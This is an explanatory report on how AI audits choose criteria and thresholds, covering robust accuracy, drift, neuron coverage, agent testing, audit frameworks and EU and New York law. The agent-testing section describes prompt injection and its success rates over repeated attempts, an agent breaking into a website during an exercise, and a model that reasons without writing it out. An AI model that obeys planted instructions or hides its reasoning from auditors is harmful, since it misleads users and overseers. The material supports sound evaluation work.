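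All these uses fall well short of a complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

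Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the text may miss more. Tools that read activations could fill this gap, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

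For now, an auditor can analyse a model's internals to find suspicious behaviour and then confirm it by other means, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. If the analysis finds nothing, the auditor can't conclude much. There is also no published threshold for when a large model counts as explained.

### Robust accuracy depends on the allowed changes

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model answers correctly under every allowed change to the input. For n test cases with correct answers yᵢ, it is

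(number of cases i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in Δ(xᵢ)) / n,

where f is the model and Δ(xᵢ) contains the original input xᵢ and all its allowed variations. If one variation out of a thousand leads to a wrong answer, the whole case counts as a failure.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 applications with verified answers and sets the threshold at 0.80. The same hiring tool might produce these results:

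| Allowed changes | Cases correct under all of them | Robust accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0.90 | Pass |
| Reordering the sections of the CV | 870 | 0.87 | Pass |
| Reordering, and up to two spelling mistakes | 815 | 0.815 | Pass |
| Reordering, spelling mistakes and rewording | 640 | 0.64 | Fail |

Allowing more kinds of changes to the input can only lower a model's robust accuracy or leave it the same. A developer who wants a pass can therefore choose a short list of allowed changes, and a report of "82% robust accuracy" tells readers very little without that list. McCormack and Bendechache note in their survey of criteria that the EU AI Act requires documentation of the metrics and thresholds for robustness in high-risk systems. Readers would also need to know the allowed changes to interpret those figures.

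An allowed change should not alter the correct answer. Deleting the driving licence from a driver's CV isn't an allowed change, because the tool ought to respond to it. Rewordings are harder to classify. "Led a team of four" and "worked in a team of four" have similar wording but different meanings, and two auditors could disagree about many such pairs.

Some auditors instead report average accuracy on altered inputs, which can be much higher than robust accuracy. Suppose there are ten allowed changes, and each one causes errors in a different 20 of the 900 applications the tool originally got right. The tool's accuracy is 88% under each change, but its robust accuracy is only 70%, because another 200 applicants would get a wrong decision under at least one change. The steel-plate model's score on altered data likewise depends on which alterations the auditors made and how they combined the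 results.

Auditors can rarely test every variant of an input. A CV with 3,000 letters has 75,000 variants with one wrong letter and about 2.8 billion with two. Auditors therefore search for variants that cause errors, and the robust accuracy they report is an upper limit, since a better search might find more errors. For some small models, auditors can prove mathematically that no allowed change alters the answer, which also gives a lower limit.

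Fixing the errors that an auditor finds may not do much to fix other errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that retraining a model on failures from one testing method did not fix the failures that another method found. After a repair, the auditor should run new tests, including some of a different kind.

### Hostile inputs, noise and drift

Robust accuracy suits hostile inputs, where somebody is looking for a change that reverses the decision. It is too strict for random noise, such as errors from scanning paper CVs. If one scanning error in 10,000 reverses a decision, the employer may reasonably accept the risk, but an applicant who can find that error and repeat it at will is a much bigger problem. For noise, the auditor can instead sample realistic errors and report average accuracy.

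Drift is a change over time in the data that a system receives, or in the relationship between the data and the correct answer. One common measure for the first kind is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category at two times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose 20% of the applications in the training data mentioned remote work, and 50% now do. Then

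PSI = 0.30 × ln(0.50 / 0.20) + (−0.30) × ln(0.50 / 0.80) ≈ 0.42.

Credit analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. These thresholds are conventions, and the hiring tool might still work well on the new applications.

The PSI can also stay near zero while a tool becomes unreliable. If the law begins to require a new safety certificate for drivers, the same applications may keep arriving, so the PSI will barely change, but the tool will invite people who no longer qualify. Detecting this requires recent cases with verified answers, which can take months to collect. Because a tool can pass a severe test against hostile inputs in January and be unreliable by June, an audit report that calls a tool "robust" should always state the kind of change tested and the date of the test.

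### What does neuron coverage measure?

Neuron coverage is much easier to compute than robust accuracy, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Pei and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a counterpart to code coverage, the measure used for ordinary software. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because a few inputs can run almost all of its code. Neuron coverage varies more. In *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits together activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. None of these tests would have met the 85% pass mark used in the steel-plate audit.

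Neuron coverage depends on how active a neuron must be before it counts. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. For the same model and test, four neurons count when the activation threshold is 0, so coverage is 0.67, but only one counts when the threshold is 0.75, so coverage is 0.17.

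Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage makes for better tests. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight models, using methods that alter images to cause errors, and added a term that pushed coverage up by different amounts. They then looked for correlations between coverage and the quality of the tests:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
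|---|---|---|
| Finds more errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Leads to a varied range of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first column would have much higher numbers if coverage were a good guide to test quality. However, the study's "errors" were successful attacks on the model, and an auditor may care about other faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to increase coverage, but they don't call coverage useless. Very low coverage might still alert an auditor to a narrow test set. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* adds to the doubts, however, because tests that raised coverage improved models no more than tests that did not.

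Neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 attempt at a better measure, avoids the activation threshold by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the first two tests.

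NLC deals with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the auditor runs the +5 and −5 tests first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. In the opposite order, it reaches 100 and stays there. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. Two auditors with the same model and the same tests could therefore reach opposite verdicts, which a suitable criterion should prevent. NLC also has no maximum, so an auditor can't tell from a score what share of the testing is complete.

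The original neuron coverage doesn't have these two faults, since a neuron stays on the list once a test has activated it. But a repeatable figure isn't much use to an auditor without evidence that a model with 85% coverage is safer to use than one with 60%, and the studies so far give little reason to expect that it is.

### Testing language models and agents

The allowed changes are harder to define for a language model than for a table of data. An auditor can reword a question, translate it or reorder the possible answers, then check whether the model still answers correctly. But some changes in wording should affect the answer. In preliminary work for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

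That is a dramatic failure under the formula for robust accuracy. Withholding the answer might be correct under a safety criterion, although a model would normally do that by declining to answer, not by giving a wrong answer. The researchers restored accuracy to 93% by suppressing one internal feature associated with refusal, which suggests that the model had not simply become confused. An auditor who saw only the two scores couldn't have determined whether the model was confused or refusing.

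Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, need tests of what they do as well as what they write. The tester gives the agent a task in a simulated workplace and checks the final state, for example whether the agent invited the right applicants and left the other records alone. One successful run isn't enough, because the same agent may act differently the next time. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The same agent can therefore meet a requirement of 90% success but fail a requirement to succeed every time.

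Agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by other people, and some of these may contain instructions meant to mislead the agent, which is called prompt injection. Testers measure how often the agent follows the planted instructions. They should also measure how often it still completes its proper task, because an agent could avoid every planted instruction by refusing to read anything, but it would then be useless.

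The number of attempts matters as much as the list of allowed changes. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a test in which attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time with ten. If an audit set the limit at 10%, the model would pass with one attempt and fail with ten. A limit based on single attempts would be hard to defend for an agent that reads a public inbox, because an attacker can send it a thousand emails.

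Testers can also change the details of a task to see which ones affect an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into a website during a security exercise, and the testers repeat the exercise but tell the agent that the site belongs to a real, unrelated company. If the agent breaks in just as often, it would score as robust on a metric that rewards unchanged behaviour. Testers therefore need to specify which changes an agent should ignore and which should make it stop.

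## How far published audit criteria differ, and why

Every AI auditor has to decide what to test and what result to accept, and researchers who have compared published audits find that these decisions vary widely. It is less clear how much of this variation is real disagreement, because the audits also cover different systems and serve different purposes.

### What the reviews counted

In the most recent of these reviews, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 for work on AI audits, added 77 documents they already had, and screened 4,259 in all. They kept 58 that went beyond the model to cover how a system's parts work with each other or with their surroundings. These documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and 33 different qualities to audit for. In 65.5% of them, the researchers proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than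 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

Each document covered about seven qualities on average. Technical performance was the most common (69%), followed by transparency (57%), and accountability and robustness (48% each). These percentages also reveal how much the documents overlap. If nᵢ of the 58 documents cover quality i, the average number of qualities that two randomly chosen documents share is

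Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (58 × 57) ≈ 2.2.

So two documents that each list about seven qualities have only about two in common.

The total of 33 depends partly on how the reviewers grouped similar terms. They counted fairness, lack of bias and non-discrimination as separate qualities, although some auditors would use the same test for all three. A few of the 33, such as making the evaluation faster, describe a good audit rather than a good AI system.

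*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) examines what auditors mean by words such as "fairness". The researchers narrowed 3,331 records from four databases to 93 studies, all from before March 2022, that discussed ethical principles at some length. Of these, 84 dealt with justice or fairness, and the researchers see some convergence on fairness and transparency. But their category for justice and fairness covers 17 terms, including "access", "consistency" and "remedy". The word "fairness" appeared in 68 studies, and the researchers sorted its meanings into ten groups.

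*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares 14 frameworks question by question. Nine came from a literature search and five from references in that literature. Sewandono sorted their 595 questions under 23 labels, some under more than one. The table gives the share of questions under four of the labels for six frameworks, including an assessment list by an EU expert group, a risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and SLADA, a short academic framework.

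| Framework | Questions | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | 135 | 19% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Dutch Court of Audit (2021) | 79 | 5% | 6% | 1% | 20% |
| NIST | 72 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 47% |
| Raji and colleagues | 23 | 17% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Akula and Garibay | 18 | 22% | 6% | 28% | 22% |
| SLADA | 7 | 0% | 43% | 14% | 14% |

Percentages can mislead because the frameworks differ so much in length. The EU list contains about 26 questions on fairness, more than Raji and colleagues' entire framework. SLADA's 43% on explainability is three questions. Frameworks from auditors and regulators averaged 75 questions, those from academics 19 and those from AI companies 16, though only two frameworks came from companies.

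*Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024) reviews work on the related problem of auditability. A system is auditable if auditors can get the documentation, logs and other evidence they need. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation "for compliance with predefined standards". Under that definition, even if a company kept a complete log of every decision its hiring tool made, an auditor would still need a standard to judge the decisions by.

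These counts do not measure disagreement directly, because different audits may rightly check different things. Fairness between ethnic groups is irrelevant to an audit of the steel-plate model, so leaving it out does not contradict an audit of a hiring tool that includes it. About a third of the documents in Davis and colleagues' review concern healthcare and an eighth concern hiring, so some of the spread is expected.

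A better test would be to give several auditors the same system and the same requirement and compare their verdicts, but the reviews contain no such experiment. New York City's law on hiring tools comes close, because every auditor there works from the same rules and the same metric. Those auditors still disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, but some of it persists even when the law sets the metric.

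### Models, systems and their surroundings

Criteria differ partly because researchers don't agree on what to examine. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, collected 791 measures for responsible AI from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and August 2023. It found that 57.3% of the measures target the model and only 3% the full system. Davis and colleagues cite this finding, but two researchers worked on both papers, so the citation is not independent confirmation.

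Rismani and colleagues found that 42.6% of the measures examined a system's output, 25.4% its interaction with users and 16.2% its data, though a measure could count in more than one category. Most of the full-system measures concerned sustainability, such as total energy consumption, and only a handful covered anything else about a whole system. The review covers published computing research, so it would not include tests that companies run privately.

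A system can fail even if all its parts work as designed. Suppose the hiring tool returns no score when it cannot read a CV's file format. A program from another supplier stores the missing score as zero, and recruiters see the applicants with the highest scores first. If this happens to 200 of 10,000 applicants, they go to the bottom of the list. The model's accuracy doesn't change, because its test data contain only readable CVs, and an impact ratio calculated from the scored applicants leaves these people out. An auditor would notice the fault by sending CVs through the whole process and checking what recruiters see.

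Davis and colleagues found three qualities that specifically address problems of this kind. Compatibility (10.3% of the documents) concerns whether connected parts work together, and would cover the missing scores. Completeness (8.6%) concerns whether anything necessary is absent, such as a country that a medical model needs to recognise. Oversight (6.9%) concerns whether somebody has the authority to step in.

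Audits that claim to cover a system may test only the model. Davis and colleagues give the example of an audit of systems for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. It reported measures such as sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the model detects. Sensitivity doesn't measure whether a hospital's doctors notice the model's warnings or act on them.

Limited access is one reason for the neglect. The parts of a system often belong to different companies, and only about a quarter of the 58 documents described a role for outside suppliers. When auditors examined AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what the auditors could check. A supplier can also cause a failure unrelated to the quality of its model. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service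 for more than 60 accounts.

Better research could reduce this source of disagreement. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced, so nobody can say with much confidence which of the 791 measures an audit should include. Researchers could follow a set of hiring tools after release, record the complaints and wrongful rejections, and check which earlier measurements had predicted them. They would still have to decide what counts as part of the system. If recruiters ignore a tool's recommendations for older applicants, an applicant may not care whose fault it is, but the developer will say that the fault lies outside its product.

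### One word for several tests

Some disagreements would disappear if auditors defined their terms. Laine and colleagues found studies that call an algorithm biased if its outputs deviate systematically from what people expect, and others that define bias as worse treatment of an already disadvantaged group. A hiring tool that credits every applicant with two extra years of experience is biased in the first sense but not the second. If a company expects its tool to copy its recruiters, and the tool rejects older applicants as often as the recruiters did, it is biased only in the second sense.

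Studies also define "transparency" differently. In some it means that people can understand the model, and in others that they can find out whose data the developers used. A company that published a full description of its training data for a model nobody can interpret would meet only the second definition. "Accountability" can mean that somebody is answerable for the system, which an auditor would check by reading contracts and job descriptions. It can also mean that the developer reports the system's performance for different groups and works to close the gaps, which an auditor would need test results to check.

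Definitions of auditing terms also differ. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it audits. A firm that certifies a client's management system would be a third-party auditor by ISO's definition and an internal one by theirs. Davis and colleagues report that nearly 75% of the audits in their review were internal, but readers can't safely compare that figure with counts based on another definition.

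Agreeing on definitions would take fairly little effort and would not require anyone to give up a principle, but it would not be enough to produce a verdict. Only 213 of the 791 measures in Rismani and colleagues' collection (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with a discussion of thresholds. For example, even if auditors agreed that a good explanation should be stable, they would still need to know how much an explanation may change before it fails.

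### Conflicting measures and different uses

Precise measures can also conflict. Equalised odds and predictive parity usually do, and LIME and SHAP can. More research is unlikely to remove these conflicts, so somebody has to choose which question the audit should answer.

Thresholds differ for a more practical reason, which is that the same error can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a steelmaker produces 10,000 plates a year, of which 500 are faulty, and a model inspects them all. The lowest acceptable recall is

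1 − (faulty plates the buyer will accept) / (faulty plates produced).

A buyer who makes garden fences might accept 150 faulty plates a year, so the model needs a recall of at least 1 − 150/500 = 0.70. A buyer who makes pressure tanks might accept only 5, which requires a recall of at least 0.99. A model with a recall of 0.90 would meet the fence maker's criterion but not the tank maker's.

The two thresholds differ, but they follow from the same rule. It is therefore reasonable for a framework not to give a number, since its authors can't know how people will use the system, but less reasonable for it not to explain how to work one out. A framework could require the auditor to state how many errors of each kind are acceptable, who accepted them and how the threshold follows from that.

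Researchers can estimate how many errors an AI system will make, but their findings can't determine how many are acceptable. A steelmaker and its customer can agree on a limit for defects in their contract, because they bear most of the losses. Applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects aren't party to the contract between its developer and the employer. If nobody represents them, the limit on errors will tend to reflect what the employer can tolerate.

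### What audits are for

An auditor working for a company that is buying a hiring tool and a journalist investigating the same tool will use different criteria, even if both do their work well, because they have different aims. The company wants to know whether the tool meets a standard, so its auditor needs criteria fixed in advance and has to check all of them. The journalist suspects that the tool discriminates and wants evidence of a serious fault, and can therefore concentrate on one problem.

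Birhane and colleagues compared such purposes across 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. They also looked at examples of auditing by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. Only some of the audits led to consequences for anyone. Among those that did, or that may have contributed to a change:

- *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial software for analysing faces, led to improvements in the products.
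- Researchers withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset, after an audit of its contents.
- The British government abandoned an algorithm for setting A-level exam grades, and another for sorting visa applications, after legal challenges by the campaign group Foxglove.

*Gender Shades* found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. It did not need an agreed threshold, because few people would have called that gap acceptable. Common criteria seem to matter less for exposing severe faults than for judging borderline systems or supporting a claim that a system is good enough.

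These comparisons cannot show that public audits work better than private ones. Birhane and colleagues chose the groups outside academia as examples, and they counted media coverage as a form of impact. Much of the work by law firms and consultancies is confidential, so a consultant who persuades a client to fix a tool before release may do a lot of good without any public record of it.

### Who pays and who sets the scope

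In confidential audits, the client often has a say in the criteria. Birhane and colleagues describe the work of the consultancies they examined as "subordinate to client needs". Laws do not necessarily change this, since according to *Outsider Oversight*, proposals for regulation have tended to favour internal audits "paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted".

Sewandono interviewed three auditors at the Dutch branch of a Big Four accounting firm, each of whom had worked on about three AI audits. They said clients mainly wanted to manage their reputation and reassure stakeholders, and that public bodies often hoped to get ahead of public inquiries. The auditors agreed on themes with the client, chose questions on those themes from existing frameworks, and asked the client for evidence on each question. Two companies with identical hiring tools could therefore undergo different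 audits, one on privacy and security and the other on fairness.

Three auditors at one firm are too few to represent the profession, but Sewandono ran into a similar difficulty in a test case. When asked to cooperate on an audit of its crowd-monitoring system, the city of Amsterdam wanted some control over which findings would become public. Sewandono therefore stopped after choosing the audit questions and did not audit the system.

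The client in an AI audit may help choose the criteria as well as pay for the work, and this choice explains more of the differences than the payment does. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those audits use common rules that the companies can't choose. Fixed criteria would leave the client in an AI audit with fewer ways to influence the result, though they would not make the auditor independent.

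Many auditors would welcome such criteria. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms or do closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They first recommend that the law require independent audits "against clearly defined standards". According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants agreed that the law should require audits and that people should know when an algorithm makes decisions about them. They disagreed about how much of the results to disclose, and said the major obstacles included the cost of audits and companies' unwillingness to undergo them.

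Auditors have a financial interest in laws that require audits, so their support for such laws deserves some caution. People can also agree that standards are needed much more easily than they can agree on the content. A consultant and a campaigner could both support "clearly defined standards" while the consultant wants a checklist of documents and the campaigner wants a limit on unequal error rates.

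### Do systems change too fast for standards?

ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, while AI companies may update a model within weeks. A test that suits one generation of systems may be useless for the next. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems (those that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images) made up only 29.3% of the sample in Davis and colleagues' review, although they were already in wide use when the researchers did their search.

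The speed of technical change explains some differences in audit criteria better than others, because criteria based on outcomes should last longer than criteria based on a particular technology. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, depends on how a neural network works inside, and within three years researchers had strong evidence against it as a guide to good testing. An auditor can still apply the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978, to a hiring tool built on the latest language model, because the rule concerns who gets selected and not how the software decides. However, new products, such as systems that write text, create new outcomes to measure.

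Rapid change also makes a single measurement less useful. Rismani and colleagues found that only a few papers in their review, all on energy use and carbon emissions, discussed how the proposed measures could support long-term monitoring. An auditor who wanted to track fairness or explainability over several years would have to work out how often to repeat the test and how large a change to investigate.

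### The case against a single set of criteria

Some of the disagreement may be worth keeping. If regulators had made neuron coverage compulsory in 2018, developers would have spent years raising a number that turned out to be a poor guide. Companies can also aim for a fixed measure and meet it without fixing the underlying problem, as New York's scoring rate allows.

A shared standard built from the most common criteria would also repeat the gaps in existing work. None of the 93 studies in Laine and colleagues' review mentioned sustainability, dignity or solidarity, so the standard would omit all three, and auditors would have less reason to develop tests for them. According to several of the studies, the right measure of fairness also depends on culture and context, which would be a problem for a worldwide standard.

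The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of researchers, reviewed 78 articles, 21 documents from industry and standards bodies, and policies from 20 countries. According to beSpacific's summary of the review, *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, the panel wants internal, external and community auditors to do complementary work. Their audits would add little to one another if they all used the same checklist.

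These are good arguments against one list of measures and thresholds for all AI systems, but they are much less convincing against common criteria for a single use, such as selecting job applicants in one country. Without shared criteria, applicants can't compare two tools that have both "passed" an audit. A minimum set of criteria would still leave auditors free to add others. Standards do risk locking in a bad measure, but that is also a reason to revise them regularly, and accounting rules change too.

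### What research can settle

If ten audit firms examined the same hiring tool under the same written requirement, researchers could see how often the firms reached the same verdict and where they differed. If most of the differences came from unclear instructions, better wording would reduce them. The experiment would be expensive, but researchers would learn much more from it about how reliable audits are than from another count of frameworks.

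An audit cannot show whether the requirement it tests is the right one. Decisions about which groups to protect, which errors matter most and how much to publish affect people with opposing interests. Developers and auditors can contribute evidence, but they have no special authority to decide for everyone else. That authority often belongs to a legislature, or to a regulator acting under a law.

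Asking the people affected can help auditors choose criteria. For the Amsterdam system, Sewandono interviewed 20 people near the cameras and asked them to rank seven audit topics by importance. Their answers narrowed the audit to questions about privacy, transparency and fairness. The sample was whoever was there on one afternoon and agreed to take part, and most people who worked in the area declined. A larger survey could show more reliably what residents cared about, but the city would still have to decide what to do if residents and shopkeepers disagreed.

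The hiring tool that failed the four-fifths rule raises the same kind of question. Reaching the threshold meant inviting more people from group B, both qualified and unqualified. An auditor can calculate how many of each, and could do so more accurately with better data. But employers and applicants may well judge differently whether 20 more chances for qualified people justify 30 more unsuccessful interviews.

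## Attempts to set common criteria in law and professional standards

Legislators, accountants, insurers and AI companies have all tried to write common audit criteria. Most of their texts are more precise about the evidence an auditor must collect than about what result is good enough. Several of the people and organizations that wrote them also sell audits or belong to professions that do.

### Turning a law into conditions

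Lam and colleagues, whose criteria for New York City's hiring law were discussed earlier, propose a general method for auditing compliance with a law or standard. In their "criterion audit", an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets a set of criteria that together amount to compliance. Each criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion, using evidence that can be obtained in practice. The criteria and at least part of the result must be public.

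This definition excludes investigations by journalists without formal access to the system. It also excludes risk assessments, because they end with a list of risks rather than a pass or fail.

The audit has five steps:

1. Scoping: the auditor learns what the system does and which tests the company has run, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. Documentation: the company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a first opinion and may ask for more documents or interviews.
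3. Verification: the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the company's staff repeat a calculation.
4. Publication: the auditor reports whether the system meets each criterion, along with the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors beforehand.
5. Certification: the system receives a certificate that shows the outcome.

Here the company runs the tests and the auditor checks them, as in the attestation engagements described earlier. Lam and colleagues prefer this arrangement because it is cheaper for companies that already have internal auditors, and because auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to judge their own work. They accept that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who relies on a company's tests can also miss whatever the company didn't think to test.

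### From a legal duty to a piece of evidence

Local Law 144 requires an impact ratio, which is calculated from the selection rate for each group. Lam and colleagues turn the law into 14 criteria with 38 sub-criteria. One criterion requires the company to define which outcomes of the tool count as positive. The table traces this criterion to the documents that the hiring company might submit.

| What the company must show | Possible evidence |
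|---|---|
| Why its definition of a positive outcome is appropriate | A memo explaining why it counts invitations to interview and not job offers |
| Why any cut-off score is appropriate | An analysis supporting a cut-off of 70 points |
| Which settings customers can change, which of these affect outcomes, how far they can change them, and why the defaults are appropriate | The settings page, and a record of how the developers chose the defaults |
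| Which settings it used in the analysis | The log of the calculation |

The questions about settings matter because the settings can decide the audit result. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. At the default cut-off of 70 points, the tool selects 400 men and 350 women, so the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. If a customer raises the cut-off to 85, the tool selects 100 men and 60 women, and the ratio falls to 0.60. This customer's applicants would learn very little from a published audit that gave only the first ratio. Because the company has to disclose the settings, a reader can at least see that the figure applies to a cut-off of 70.

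If a ratio falls below 0.8, the company must explain why the group is at a disadvantage. So the four-fifths rule determines when the company owes an explanation, not whether the tool fails. Another criterion covers statistical significance. For samples of 30 or more, the company has to use the test statistic

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. At the default cut-off, z = 0.05 / 0.0217 ≈ 2.3. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the tool treated men and women alike. The ratio of 0.875 is therefore above four-fifths, although the gap is statistically significant. The criterion fixes the method of calculation and doesn't say what should follow from a significant gap.

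Lam and colleagues also include criteria that the law doesn't mention. Someone at the company must be accountable for the risk of bias, have influence over changes to the product, and have carried out these duties before the audit began. The company must also have assessed the tool's risks within the past year. They added these criteria because a calculation can be correct and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact applicants on the first page of results. The auditor reading it should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who can then ask whether the ratio reflects who appears on that page.

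### Where judgement remains

Twelve of the 38 sub-criteria ask the company to justify a choice, and the auditor must decide whether the justification is good enough. One auditor might accept "our customers asked for it" as the reason for a cut-off score of 70, while another might want evidence that applicants who score 70 do better at the job. The method makes such disagreements easier to find, because both auditors must give an opinion on the same narrow question, but it doesn't make the opinion unambiguous, which the definition requires.

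A company can comply with Local Law 144 without a risk assessment, so it could avoid an audit with these extra criteria and hire a firm that only checks the arithmetic. Accountants call the search for a lenient auditor "opinion shopping". Lam and colleagues acknowledge that little prevents it, and that an auditing firm takes a business risk if it adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires.

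All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that has carried out such audits since 2022, and they disclose that wider use of audits is in their business interest. Their complaint that companies don't have to pass the city's audit still deserves attention, because anyone can confirm it by reading the law.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The provider, usually the developer, must carry out the assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

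Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets them too, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. No outsider has to take part, although market surveillance authorities can demand the documents later.

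The Act requires outside assessment in fewer cases. Providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, must use a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) unless they have fully applied the relevant standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment.

The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, so Lam and colleagues go too far in writing that it offers no guidelines on independence. But their claim is fair for job applicants, because the company that sells a hiring tool also assesses whether the tool complies with the Act.

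Unlike a New York bias audit, the assessment doesn't expire after a year. The provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the hiring company describes in advance how its tool will keep learning from new applications, those changes don't require a new assessment. An update that lets the tool also rank existing staff for promotion probably would require one.

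### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Like Article 10's rules on data, this requirement specifies what providers must address but doesn't set a threshold.

EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must show compliance another way.

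In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on quality management. That month CEN and CENELEC also adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

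The delay in the standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. If the standards are still missing by then, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which give providers the same presumption of conformity.

The standards should make audits more consistent, but probably more in their methods than in their thresholds. The same Act covers hiring tools, credit scoring and exam marking, and no single accuracy figure would suit all three. An accuracy standard might specify how to choose a metric, build a test set and report uncertainty. The hiring company could follow it and declare that its tool selects at least 80% of qualified applicants, while a competitor could follow it and declare 60%. An assessor could verify both figures and compare them, which would be an improvement,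 but employers and authorities would still have to decide whether 60% is appropriate.

Critics also object to who writes the standards, because most campaign groups can't afford to send experts to years of committee meetings as companies can. Standards bodies have also traditionally charged for their documents, although the criteria in an assurance engagement must be available to the people who rely on the result. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

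### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover far more than AI, but they include compliance with duties on the recommender systems that choose what users see.

One duty is to explain, in "plain and intelligible language", the main parameters that a recommender system uses. An auditor checking this starts with the platform's own definition of plain language, because under the Commission's detailed rules the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. One platform might use a readability score, and another a survey in which most users say they understand the text. The auditor can criticise these benchmarks and choose other criteria.

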